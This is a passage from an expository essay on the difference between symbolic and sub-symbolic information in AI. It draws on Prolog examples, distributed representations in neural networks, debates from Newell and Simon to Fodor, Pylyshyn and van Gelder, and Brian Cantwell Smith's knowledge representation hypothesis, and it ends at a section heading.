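# Symbolic and sub-symbolic information in artificial intelligence, and the knowledge representation hypothesis

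## Two ways a machine can hold information

A computer can hold the fact that snow is white in two ways. A programmer can write the fact as a sentence in a formal language, such as `colour(snow,white)`, and store it with other sentences. To answer a question about snow, a separate procedure searches the store, finds the sentence and produces the answer. Engineers can instead train a neural network on many questions and answers until it outputs "white" when asked the colour of snow. Nobody writes the fact into the network, and someone who inspects it finds a long list of numbers. Researchers in artificial intelligence call the stored sentence symbolic information because it belongs to a declarative language whose expressions have a settled interpretation. They call the information in the network sub-symbolic because it sits in structures whose parts people cannot read as statements.

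Most people who work with computers can quickly tell these two cases apart. Explaining the difference is much harder and requires some vocabulary, mostly from logic and the early theory of computing.

### The sentence in the store

The store and the network share a proposition. In *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a textbook on symbolic methods, Brachman and Levesque (2004) describe a proposition as the idea that a simple declarative sentence expresses, and they emphasize that it can be true or false. "Snow is white", "la neige est blanche" and `colour(snow,white)` are three sentences that express one proposition. The proposition is abstract, something like a division of all the ways the world could be into those where snow is white and those where it isn't. A machine cannot store an abstraction, so it stores symbols, which are characters or groups of characters from a fixed alphabet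 that stand for something else.

If the store also contains `colour(vegetation,green)`, then the symbol `colour` occurs in it twice. Logicians say that there is one symbol type here and two tokens of it. The tokens are physical, two patches of charge in a memory chip, and the type is the kind to which both belong. (People who build language models use "token" for something else, the word or piece of a word that a model takes in or puts out.)

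The syntax of a language determines which strings of symbols are well formed. Its semantics determines what the strings stand for, and so what would make a sentence true. A machine can manipulate symbols by syntax alone and still produce results that are correct under the semantics. Brachman and Levesque illustrate this with binary addition. To add 1011 and 10, a machine rearranges marks according to a rule until it has 1101. The rule refers only to marks, not quantities, but 1011 stands for eleven, 10 for two and 1101 for thirteen, so the machine has added correctly. They trace back to Leibniz the view that reasoning is the same sort of calculation, with sentences in place of numerals.

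A collection of sentences that a system reasons with in this way is a knowledge base. The textbook's example is a tiny program in Prolog, a programming language built on logic, that prints the colours of things. Its knowledge base includes the sentences about snow and vegetation, `madeof(grass,vegetation)`, and a rule that a thing has the colour of whatever it is made of. The program is run by an interpreter, which is a program that reads expressions in a language and carries them out. Given a query about snow, the interpreter goes down the list until the query matches a sentence, and prints "white". No sentence states the colour of grass, so the interpreter has to infer it. The query matches the rule, and the interpreter finds that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green.

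Brachman and Levesque compare this with a program that produces exactly the same outputs but has no knowledge base. It has a separate instruction for each object, such as to print "It's white" if the input is snow. That information is procedural because it specifies what to do, whereas `colour(snow,white)` is declarative because it states what is the case. Both programs wrongly print yellow for the sky. In the declarative program, correcting one sentence about the sky fixes every routine that uses colours, and a programmer who later wants a list of all the white things can write a routine that uses the sentences already there. The procedural program has no such sentences for a new routine to use.

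A procedural system runs faster because it doesn't have to search, and it may be enough for a fixed set of tasks. Brachman and Levesque suspect that declarative form is useful when nobody can say in advance how a piece of knowledge will be used, though they concede that nobody has a definitive answer. For example, a person who reads that about half of Peru's population lives in the Andes can learn the fact without knowing what they will later use it for.

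### The pattern in the weights

The basic idea of a neural network has not changed since its origins, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out. It consists of units, which are very simple stand-ins for neurons, and directed links between them. Each link has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects the next. Each unit has an activation, a number that changes with every input and depends on the weighted activations of the units that feed into it:

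$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of unit *i*, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of its link to unit *j*, and *f* is a simple fixed function.

In the simplest design, a question about the colour of snow is encoded as activations on the network's input units. These produce activations in the next layer, and so on up to the output units. Each output unit stands for one possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest activation. Before training, that answer is arbitrary. During training, a learning algorithm, nearly always backpropagation, compares the output with the right answer and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network answers "white". The activations disappear when the next question arrives but the weights stay, so if the fact about snow is stored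 anywhere between questions, it is in the weights. A large current model has billions or trillions of weights.

Whether a person could find a piece of information in a network depends on how the network represents it. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) drew the contrast between local and distributed representations that the field still uses. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element, such as one unit for snow, another for milk and another for coal. The structure of the network then mirrors the structure of the knowledge, and a person who knows what each unit represents can read it. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine* (Pineda, 2018) restates this as a relation between memory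 units and the things they represent, which is one-to-one in the local case and many-to-many in the distributed case. It adds that a representation is distributed only when items share memory cells, so an item that fills several cells is still local if no other item uses them.

Suppose that a network has four units, and that snow switches on units 1 and 2, milk switches on 1 and 3, and coal switches on 2 and 4. No single unit represents snow. A strong link from unit 1 to the answer "white" helps with both snow and milk, so cutting it damages both, and no link holds only the fact about snow. According to Hinton and colleagues, a pattern that is not currently active in such a memory does not exist anywhere, and the network can only re-create it, because training has set the connections so that it will.

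Their best-known example is about apes and onions. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a bit more likely that gorillas do. A distributed network makes this generalization automatically. Learning the new fact changes the weights on links from the units in the chimpanzee pattern, and the gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so its effects change too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further adjustments weaken the link between onions and the units that all apes share, and the liking becomes specific to chimpanzees. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalizing.

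Distributed representations can also be more accurate. Suppose a network has to record the position of a point in a space of *k* dimensions. If each of *n* units covers its own small zone, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*. If the zones are large and overlap, so that every point activates many units, Hinton and colleagues show that accuracy is proportional to *n* · *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, where *r* is the radius of a zone. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times as accurate, even though each unit on its own is less specific. The method fails when many points are present close together, because their patterns interfere with one another. Engineers therefore have good reasons to give up a layout that people can read.

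Hinton and colleagues reject the view that distributed representations and symbols are rivals. They offer distributed patterns as one way of implementing more abstract schemes such as semantic networks (diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links), though they expect the abstract scheme to capture only the coarse features of what the network does. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, each neuron must represent something, and its representation is local relative to that thing. "Distributed" therefore describes a relation between two kinds of representation, such as concepts and neurons, much as "moving" describes an object relative to something else.

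### Machines made of other machines

The Prolog program and the neural network will usually run on the same sort of computer, and the theory of what such computers can do starts from the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing devised in the 1930s. It is an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a scanner that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table gives the action to take (read, write a symbol, move left or move right) and the next state. This simple device can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, given enough time and tape.

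Pineda observes that the tape is a local format, since no symbol on it belongs to more than one word. He also distinguishes three things that people often confuse when they talk about a machine's memory: the physical cells, the strings of symbols in the cells, and the meanings that human interpreters assign to the strings. The table operates on the strings regardless of their meanings.

Programmers seldom think about cells. They think about words, lists and sentences, which belong to a virtual machine, a machine that exists because a program on another machine makes it behave as specified. Poplog's *How a programming language is specified* (1998), a primer by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, explains that nobody who opened the computer's case would see the lists, which exist as a kind of interpretation of switches turning on and off at a lower level. One physical computer can support a Prolog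 virtual machine and a quite different one for Pop-11, another language. Programmers have also built a Prolog machine on top of the Pop-11 machine, so that several layers run at once with something physical at the bottom. Neural networks fit into the same stack because engineers normally simulate them with standard programs on standard computers.

### From symbol systems to trained networks

Both approaches are as old as the field. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003), in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation*, point to a symposium on information theory where each camp gave a talk on 11 September 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, and Rochester, Holland, Haibt and Duda presented a simulation of groups of neurons. For about the next twenty years, the symbolic programs were much more successful.

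In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon proposed as a general law that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They called this the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, joined into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. By "necessary" Newell and Simon meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to produce general intelligence.

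Newell and Simon treated their physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. Their evidence for sufficiency was the growing list of programs that played chess or solved puzzles. Their evidence for necessity came from psychological studies in which symbolic programs matched the steps of people solving problems aloud. They also counted the lack of a serious competitor in the hypothesis's favour. The competitors they discussed were behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, and this argument has held up less well than the other two.

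Neural networks were in a slump at the time. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 had learned to recognise letters by adjusting its weights, but in the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of its kind cannot perform whole classes of computation. According to Eliasmith and Bechtel, Rosenblatt knew that extra layers of adjustable weights would solve the problem, but he had no rule for training them. The revival came in 1986 with *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection that includes the paper on distributed representations. In its opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people are so much better than machines at seeing, understanding language and remembering what is relevant. In another chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams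 (1986) addressed how to train networks with hidden units, which lie between input and output. They noted that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and must rely on the coding that the outside world provides. This research programme became known as connectionism.

The dispute that followed was often bitter. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, thought it was misguided because networks reasoned badly, logical systems handled approximate and uncertain connections badly, and machines would need both. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls them "purely connectionist models," though they also write and run programs.

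Such systems raise two questions. The first is what makes information symbolic. A sentence like `colour(snow,white)` is in a formal language, people can read it, and it affects what the program prints. Information can have some of these features without the others, and Brian Cantwell Smith's knowledge representation hypothesis of 1982 is an attempt to say which of them matter. The second question is whether the answer depends on the level at which one describes the machine. The sentence about snow is also a pattern of charge in a chip, which nobody can read as a statement, while the weights of a network are also numerals in a file that any programmer can print out.

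## How the line is drawn, and why it stays informal

People who try to define symbolic information pick out different properties of a stored sentence like `colour(snow,white)`, so they disagree about systems that have some of those properties but not others.

### Three definitions

Pineda stays closest to the everyday usage of AI researchers, which contrasts declarative languages with opaque structures. His symbolic examples are semantic networks, logic-based knowledge bases, and the programming languages Prolog and Lisp. His sub-symbolic examples are neural networks, procedures, the genes in genetic algorithms, and clusters in vector spaces. A genetic algorithm searches for a good design by copying and randomly altering coded descriptions of the best designs so far, and the genes are pieces of those descriptions. In a vector space, each item is a list of numbers treated as a position, and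 similar items lie close together and form clusters.

Under this definition, information is symbolic because of the language it is in, but sub-symbolic because it is opaque to people. It could therefore be both, like a million logical sentences with unhelpful names, or neither, like a short procedure that any programmer can follow. Pineda's own lists are also in tension, since procedures are on the sub-symbolic list and Lisp, in which people mostly write procedures, is on the symbolic one.

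*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gave the prefix "sub" a more exact meaning, though for models of the mind rather than AI systems in general. A symbolic model has one symbol for a thing, but the models Smolensky favoured have many subsymbols, each of which is the activity of a single unit in a network. A unit stands for something finer than the concepts people consciously use when they think about the task. For example, David Rumelhart and James McClelland's network for turning English verbs into their past tenses represents "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky also pointed out that a symbolic program matches and rearranges symbols, whereas a network combines subsymbols only by arithmetic.

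Smolensky's main illustration came from Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, who suggested in a 1984 debate that one could find a network's representation of coffee by taking the pattern of active units for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky worked through this with imaginary units that are coarser than real subsymbols but easier to follow. The subtraction leaves units for brown liquid with a flat top surface, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid and a burnt smell. Together these represent coffee, but specifically coffee in a cup. Starting from a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee would leave something quite different.

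So the network represents coffee with a family of patterns rather than a single one, and because these patterns overlap, they have similar effects on what the network does next. A Prolog program gets that consistency by using the same symbol every time. Smolensky concluded that the context of a symbol consists of the other symbols in the expression, while the context of a subsymbolic pattern changes the pattern itself.

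Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), thought that the fineness of a representation was irrelevant to whether it is symbolic. They agreed that networks represent things, and said that sub-symbolic theories merely "slice them thinner". Symbolic theorists had been breaking speech sounds, images and word meanings into small features for years, and a programmer can write a Prolog sentence about a feature such as roundedness.

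Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish the two camps by whether representations have parts that combine by a syntax. They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first has one rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The rule works because the expression `A&B` physically contains the expression `A`. The second machine is a network in which node 1, labelled "A&B", has a link to node 2, labelled "A", so exciting the first node excites the second. Node 1 has no part that means A. Its label contains "A", but the label is only on the diagram, and the network would run the same way with any other label. The tape machine's rule also turns `(AvBvC)&(DvEvF)` into `(AvBvC)`, whereas the network would need new nodes and a new link to make that inference.

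Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that distributing node 1 over a thousand units wouldn't help. The node would then have parts, but those parts wouldn't have meanings of their own at the level where the node means "A and B".

### Six criteria and seven systems

Some researchers stopped looking for a single test. In *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* (1991), Blank, Meeden and Marshall observed that people usually describe each side by its tendencies, and placed the two sides at opposite corners of a cube. Its three dimensions are the type of representation, how representations combine, and how the system functions. They put formal logic in one corner, a standard trained network in the other, and several real programs in between.

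One of these was BoltzCONS, a memory for lists and trees. Each of its units responds to a random selection of all the possible trees, and the program stores a tree by switching on every unit that responds to it. Different trees share units, so the memory's contents gradually degrade as the program stores and deletes trees, which is typical of a distributed network. But like a symbol in logic, each tree's pattern of units is arbitrary and never changes, and nothing in it reflects how the program uses the tree.

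The definitions and tendencies so far mix at least six criteria:

- Declared semantics: has someone settled what the expressions stand for, so that each of them states something true or false?
- Combinatorial structure: do larger expressions contain smaller ones with their own meanings, and does the processing depend on this?
- Discreteness: does every element take one of a limited set of distinct values, with nothing in between?
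- Local storage: does each item have its own place, so that deleting it leaves the others intact?
- Legibility: can a person who knows the notation read the information and say what it amounts to?
- Authorship: did a person write it, rather than a program deriving it from data?

Discreteness is a poor guide, even though it looks like the most exact of the six. The philosopher Paul Churchland used it to separate the two approaches, on the grounds that a digital machine can only approximate functions over the real numbers. Eliasmith and Bechtel call this misleading, because networks almost always run on digital values and there is evidence that brains don't use continuous values either.

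Smolensky thought that continuity was essential, so he had to account for networks such as the Boltzmann machine, whose units are only on or off. He argued that the 1s and 0s in such a network are numbers that it multiplies by weights, and that the equations would work equally well for values in between. He also pointed out that replacing the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve had transformed what networks could learn. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the kind of processing more important than whether the values are discrete.

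People usually write symbolic models by hand, while sub-symbolic models usually learn from training, but there are exceptions on both sides. BoltzCONS gets its distributed patterns from random assignment, not training. In a comment left in the draft of Eliasmith and Bechtel's article, one writer objects that they always compute a network's weights directly. Another comment points out that genetic algorithms have also generated symbolic models.

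The table below gives answers for seven systems, and "yes" is always the answer one would expect of symbolic information. The first two systems are the Prolog knowledge base about colours and a copy of it with meaningless names. The third is a short routine that a programmer wrote to sort a list. The fourth is a hypothetical decision tree with a million branches. It classifies cases by a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain figure, and a learning program chose the questions.

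The fifth is a Bayesian network, a diagram of named variables such as "rain" and "wet grass" with arrows between them. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. In this example, an expert drew the arrows and a program estimated the probabilities. The sixth is a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text, one list per word. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) shows part of the 300-number list for "airplane" from a system called Word2Vec. The last is a genetic algorithm's genome, in this case a fixed-length string of 0s and 1s.

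| System | Declared semantics | Combinatorial structure | Discreteness | Local storage | Legibility | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog knowledge base | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same base, meaningless names | yes, if someone keeps a key | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hand-written sorting routine | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Very large learned decision tree | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
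| Bayesian network | yes | no | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Word vectors | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Genetic algorithm's genome | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Some of these answers need defending. The sorting routine gets "no" for declared semantics because its lines are instructions, which aren't true or false. The genome also gets "no". An engineer may have decided that its first eight bits set the length of a wing, but those bits aren't true or false either. The Bayesian network gets "no" for combinatorial structure because it has a fixed set of variables and can't build new expressions out of old ones. Word vectors are the hardest case for local storage. Each word has its own row, which a programmer could delete without harming the rest. But the information in the row for "airplane", such as that airplanes are vehicles and that they fly, is spread over the same 300 numbers,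 so nobody could delete one of those facts alone.

No two columns match, though some are close. Combinatorial structure and discreteness differ only for the genome. Discreteness and local storage differ only for the Bayesian network, where each probability has its own cell but can take any value from 0 to 1. A reader who disputes one of these answers could make two columns match, but other examples would still distinguish the two properties. For instance, a row of dials stores continuous values in separate places.

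The Prolog knowledge base gets "yes" in every column and the word vectors get "no" in every column, which is why people can easily tell a logic program from a neural network. Pineda's two lists follow the first column, where procedures, vectors and genes all get "no". Fodor and Pylyshyn's distinction follows the second. The sorting routine is therefore symbolic by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition but not by Pineda's, and the reverse is true of the Bayesian network.

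### What a name contributes

The renamed knowledge base shows how much of a program's legibility comes from its English names. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made a harsher version of this complaint about "wishful mnemonics", names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL that researchers gave to pieces of their programs. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", and should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott by way of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who revived the phrase to name one of the fallacies in her own list about AI.

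Suppose a programmer applies this advice to the colours program, changing `colour(snow,white)` to `g1(g2,g3)` and renaming everything else consistently. The interpreter finds the same matches in the same order, and answers "g3" instead of "white". Blank and colleagues make the same point about a symbolic model of restaurants, which would work equally well with `xyz` in place of `waiter`. In a trained network, by contrast, replacing the pattern for a waiter with an arbitrary new one would produce very different results, because the network relies on the pattern's similarity to others. The spelling of a symbol doesn't affect a Prolog program, but renaming `snow` in only one of several sentences would break it, because the sentences would no longer match.

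The renamed sentences still have a structure, and a patient reader could work out that one of them is a rule by which things inherit a property from other things, but not that the property is colour. Let `g1` mean "has the language", `g2` Brazil and `g3` Portuguese. Let vegetation become France, green become French, grass become Lyon, and "is made of" become "is in". The program then means that Brazil has the language Portuguese, France has the language French, Lyon is in France, and a place has the language of whatever it is in. This reading fits the program as well as the original does, and only a key kept outside the program could settle which is meant.

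The original program has the same gap, although it's easy to miss. Prolog fixes what a rule is and how names combine, but not what `snow` stands for. The programmer does that by choosing an English word and relying on readers to know it. So the "settled interpretation" in the definition of symbolic information comes partly from the language and partly from agreement among the people who use it. Legibility depends even more on people, and also on size. A person who can follow a single branch of the decision tree still couldn't read a million of them and say what the tree has learned.

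### Stating and doing

Declared semantics seems to separate procedures clearly from knowledge bases. In the 1970s, AI researchers argued at length about whether to give machines knowledge as statements or as procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert took the procedural side. They held that intelligence is the ability to use large amounts of diverse knowledge procedurally, and that a few general, uniform principles would not produce it. The dispute was related to an older one in philosophy. The reading list *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* begins with Gilbert Ryle's paper on knowing how and knowing that, followed by Terry Winograd's 1975 essay on frames and the controversy.

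According to *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), the psychologists Dienes and Perner later drew on Winograd for the idea that a procedure contains only implicitly what a declarative version makes explicit. The sorting routine is a good example. Suppose it goes through a list comparing neighbours, swaps them whenever the larger comes first, and repeats this until it completes a pass without a swap. The resulting list is in ascending order and no item is missing. No line of the routine states either fact, although a mathematician could prove both from the lines.

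Yet every line of the routine has a settled meaning. The specification of the programming language determines what a swap does at least as precisely as logic determines what a sentence means. A settled interpretation therefore can't distinguish the knowledge base from the routine, so the distinction depends entirely on the word "declarative".

It is hard for that word to do so, because one piece of text can be a statement and a procedure at once. In Prolog, the rule about inherited colours is

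`colour(X,C) :- madeof(X,Y), colour(Y,C).`

As a statement, this means that X has colour C if X is made of Y and Y has colour C. As a procedure, it finds the colour of X by finding what X is made of and then finding the colour of that. Swapping the two conditions after the `:-` sign changes the procedure but not the statement, since "P and Q" means the same as "Q and P". If the user asks for the colour of water, about which the program has no information, the original version looks for what water is made of, finds nothing and stops. The swapped version first looks for anything that has a colour, which leads it back to the same rule, and it repeats this until it runs out of memory.

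Procedures have also been central to symbolic AI. Around 1970, Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that answered questions about a simulated world of blocks and moved them on request. Eliasmith and Bechtel list it among the successes of the symbolic approach. But Winograd had put much of its knowledge into procedures, which he described in the title of his thesis as a representation for data. That knowledge was sub-symbolic by Pineda's lists. The report *Dimensions of Representation* (1975) has a heading for "procedural declarative tradeoffs", which is probably a better way to think about it, since most large programs contain both procedural and declarative knowledge.

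### Joined end to end, or blended

Combinatorial structure looks like a firmer way to draw the line, because Fodor and Pylyshyn tied it to the physical fact that the token of `A&B` contains a token of `A`. But van Gelder (1989) showed in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* that a representation can have parts without physically containing their tokens. He developed the argument in *Compositionality* (1990).

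Most notations build an expression by joining its parts end to end, so the parts are still there in the result. Van Gelder calls this concatenative. A scheme is functionally compositional if there are general and reliable processes that build expressions from their parts and take them apart again, whether or not the parts survive in between. His example uses a method that the logician Kurt Gödel devised for turning formulas into numbers. Give the sign for "not" the number 3 and the letter P the number 5. To encode "not P", raise the first prime number to the power 3 and the second to the power 5, and multiply:

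$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 8 \times 243 = 1944$$

The number 1944 can be divided by 2 three times and by 3 five times, so we can recover 3 and 5 from it in the right order. But neither numeral appears in "1944". Van Gelder adds in a footnote that every written 5 has a flat top, and nothing in "1944" has one.

Nobody would compute with such numerals in practice, but researchers had already built networks that work on the same principle. Jordan Pollack trained one to compress a sequence of items into a pattern over its hidden units and then recover the items in order. Van Gelder reports that analysis of the patterns found no features that could count as tokens of the items, and he writes that "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

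The criterion in the table can therefore be read in two ways. Pollack's network lacks combinatorial structure if an expression must physically contain its parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn require, but has it if the parts need only be recoverable. Van Gelder reserved "symbolic" for the stricter sense, so in his usage Pollack's patterns are compositional representations of symbolic structures but are not themselves symbolic.

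The difference affects what a machine can do. A Lisp program has to step past the first three items of a list to test the fourth, as Blank and colleagues note, while a network can operate on a whole compressed pattern at once. Researchers have trained networks to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive form without decoding either. Eliasmith and Bechtel report that such networks make more errors as the strings get longer, so they are compositional only up to a point, whereas a Gödel numeral works for formulas of any length. In *Connectionism and Systematicity*, Phillips argued that van Gelder's distinction isn't the critical one, and that what matters is how the processes for building expressions relate to the processes for taking them apart. On either view, physical containment no longer clearly separates symbolic from sub-symbolic representations.

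### "Representational" and "non-representational"

AI researchers also often draw this line by calling symbolic systems representational and sub-symbolic systems non-representational. Pineda reports this usage but concedes in a footnote that it is informal and "somehow contradictory", because distributed and procedural representations would then count as non-representational. In the next section he agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn that networks and symbol systems are both representational, since people interpret the stored structures in both as standing for something.

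Pineda can consistently call networks both representational and non-representational because he uses the word in two senses. In the first, it means only that their states stand for something. The second comes from Brian Smith's knowledge representation hypothesis, which requires that an observer be able to state the system's knowledge as propositions and that the parts carrying this knowledge also cause the system's behaviour. Pineda calls networks non-representational in this second sense.

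Pineda (2019), in *The Mode of Computing*, put the two distinctions at right angles to each other:

| | Symbolic | Sub-symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Strong AI | Neural networks, specific algorithms |
| Non-representational | Weak AI | Embedded architectures |

Strong AI is the philosopher John Searle's name for the view that a computer with the right program would really understand things. Pineda uses weak AI for the view that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. Embedded architectures are robot control systems in the style of Rodney Brooks, who argued that such systems could do without representations.

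Neural networks have moved to the top, representational row, although early in the same paper Pineda still describes them as opaque structures that nobody can render as sets of propositions. The meaning of "representational" has changed. Strong AI and weak AI are views about the same programs with the same symbols and disagree only about whether the machine understands. If "representational" still meant that an observer can state the contents as propositions, both would belong in the top row. In the new table it means something closer to having meanings in mind, which Pineda introduces as a second sense of representation. The Prolog knowledge base, a model case of a representational system under the old usage, therefore drops to the bottom row unless one believes that it understands what it stores.

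Even this doesn't quite explain the right-hand column. Neural networks are in the top row because connectionists intend them to represent things, not because anyone has shown that they understand. Pineda says that researchers also built embedded architectures from algorithms and neural networks, "but now under the assumption that such models were not representational". The same network could therefore go in either box, depending on its builder's theory.

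Pineda concludes that the line between symbolic and sub-symbolic is "a product of human interpretation" rather than a property of the machine, because a Turing machine handles everything on its tape in the same way, as strings of symbols. The renamed knowledge base supports him on names and legibility. But some of the other criteria don't depend on interpretation, even though people decide which properties to call symbolic. For example, deleting the sentence about snow leaves the sentence about vegetation intact, while deleting a link from a distributed network may damage what it stores about both.

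### What a rough line is good for

An informal line is still useful for choosing tools, because the six criteria usually go together in the systems people build. According to Eliasmith and Bechtel, minor damage to a symbolic network of concepts removes whole concepts, while the same damage to a trained network makes it somewhat less accurate. They also say that symbolic systems easily handle expressions inside expressions, while trained networks are better at picking up statistical regularities in sights and sounds. Pineda gives a bank's customer database as an example of information that doesn't belong in a neural network. A bank needs every record to be exact, and it needs to correct one without changing another.

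The line can also help researchers ask questions. Silver and Mitchell want to know how people and machines get from symbolic language to sub-symbolic processes and back. They define a symbol very loosely, as any mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, including a statue or a holiday souvenir. This definition would not help with the table of seven systems, but it lets them separate the brain activity that encodes a written word from the activity that encodes what the word refers to, and they describe experiments that measured both.

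In these experiments, people looked at nouns and line drawings while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains every millisecond. A program trained on the recordings could distinguish long words from short ones, with 80 to 90% accuracy, from activity 100 to 150 milliseconds after the word appeared. It could distinguish words for living things from other words only from about 150 to 200 milliseconds, and words for graspable things from 200 to 250. The brain apparently encodes the look of a word first and builds up its meaning afterwards. The experiments didn't need an exact definition of a symbol, because any plausible line between symbolic and sub-symbolic information would separate the length of a word from the graspability of a hammer.

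The rough line is less reliable for inferring one property from another in an unusual system. A bank customer who hears that a symbolic program rejected her loan application may expect someone at the bank to be able to read the program and explain the decision. If the program is a decision tree with a million branches, an employee can trace the branch that led to her rejection but can't say what policy the whole tree follows. She would learn more by asking directly how legible the program is.

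## Brian Smith's knowledge representation hypothesis

A Prolog file can include comments, which are lines for human readers that the interpreter skips. If a programmer copies `colour(snow,white)` into a comment, the copy still has a settled meaning and is as discrete and legible as the original. It would meet five of the six criteria in the table of seven systems, but deleting it would not change what the program does. Those criteria mostly describe what information is like, whereas Brian Cantwell Smith's hypothesis covers both that and whether the information has any effect.

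Smith stated the hypothesis as a doctoral student at MIT, in the prologue to *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982). There he designed a version of the programming language Lisp whose programs could inspect and change how the machine ran them, an ability he called reflection. Researchers who wanted machines to reason about their own reasoning usually proposed giving them representations of that reasoning. This proposal assumes that machines reason about everything else by manipulating representations, and Smith stated that assumption as his hypothesis.

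### The wording, phrase by phrase

*The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport, 2004) gives two versions of Smith's hypothesis. In the longer version, any process that reasons intelligently about the world must contain "a field of structures, of a roughly linguistic sort", which represent its knowledge and beliefs. An inner process computes with these structures and reacts only to their form. For example, Smith knows that the sun sets each evening, so his mind would have to contain a language-like structure that represents this fact in some internal code.

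People usually quote the shorter version, which begins, "Any mechanically embodied intelligent process will be comprised of structural ingredients". These ingredients must meet two conditions. First, "we as external observers naturally take" them to represent a propositional account of what the whole process knows. Second, however observers interpret them, they "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

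The shorter version no longer requires the structures to be roughly linguistic, so a pattern that looks nothing like a sentence could qualify if observers naturally took it to state something.

"Structural ingredients" are parts of a process, and Smith insisted on distinguishing these parts from the whole. A person thinks about sunsets, while at best some part of her mind inspects a representation of a sunset. He saw no more reason to expect her to be able to inspect that representation herself than to expect a camera to photograph its own shutter.

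The phrase "naturally take" makes the first condition depend on people, without specifying which people or how much they may know about the machine. Smith added that the reading should presumably come from the best explanation of how the process works, which rules out fanciful readings. The condition still depends on people, though, because nobody without the key would naturally take the renamed sentence `g1(g2,g3)` to be about snow.

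A "propositional account" is a set of statements that can be true or false. This definition was narrower than what many researchers had in mind. In a survey of the field that Smith cited, most respondents said their symbols represented things in the world rather than knowledge about those things. They might have described a structure as representing Don Quixote tilting at a windmill, but not as representing the fact that he was doing so. This surprised Smith, who concluded that most of them didn't think they were representing knowledge at all. They thought knowing something consists in having representations.

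The last phrase, "formal but causal and essential", contains three requirements. A part's role is formal if the machine responds only to the part's shape, such as the spelling of a symbol. It is causal if the part affects what the machine does. "Essential" is the vaguest of the three, but it most naturally means that the machine would not behave in the relevant way without the part. The comment in the Prolog file is not essential, because the machine would behave the same way without it.

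Smith gives the example of a process that knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. Observers would come to believe that it knows this from its behaviour, for instance from its answers about where dinosaurs probably lived or its reaction to theories about why they died out. If the hypothesis is right, they could then look inside and find a particular ingredient that they understood as representing the fact that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, and that had also led the process to give those answers. A machine that stored an encyclopedia article about dinosaurs but never consulted it would meet only the first condition. If a machine instead gave the right answers because of a million small adjustments, none of which observers could read as being about dinosaurs, it would meet only the second.

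### An assumption that Smith reported and doubted

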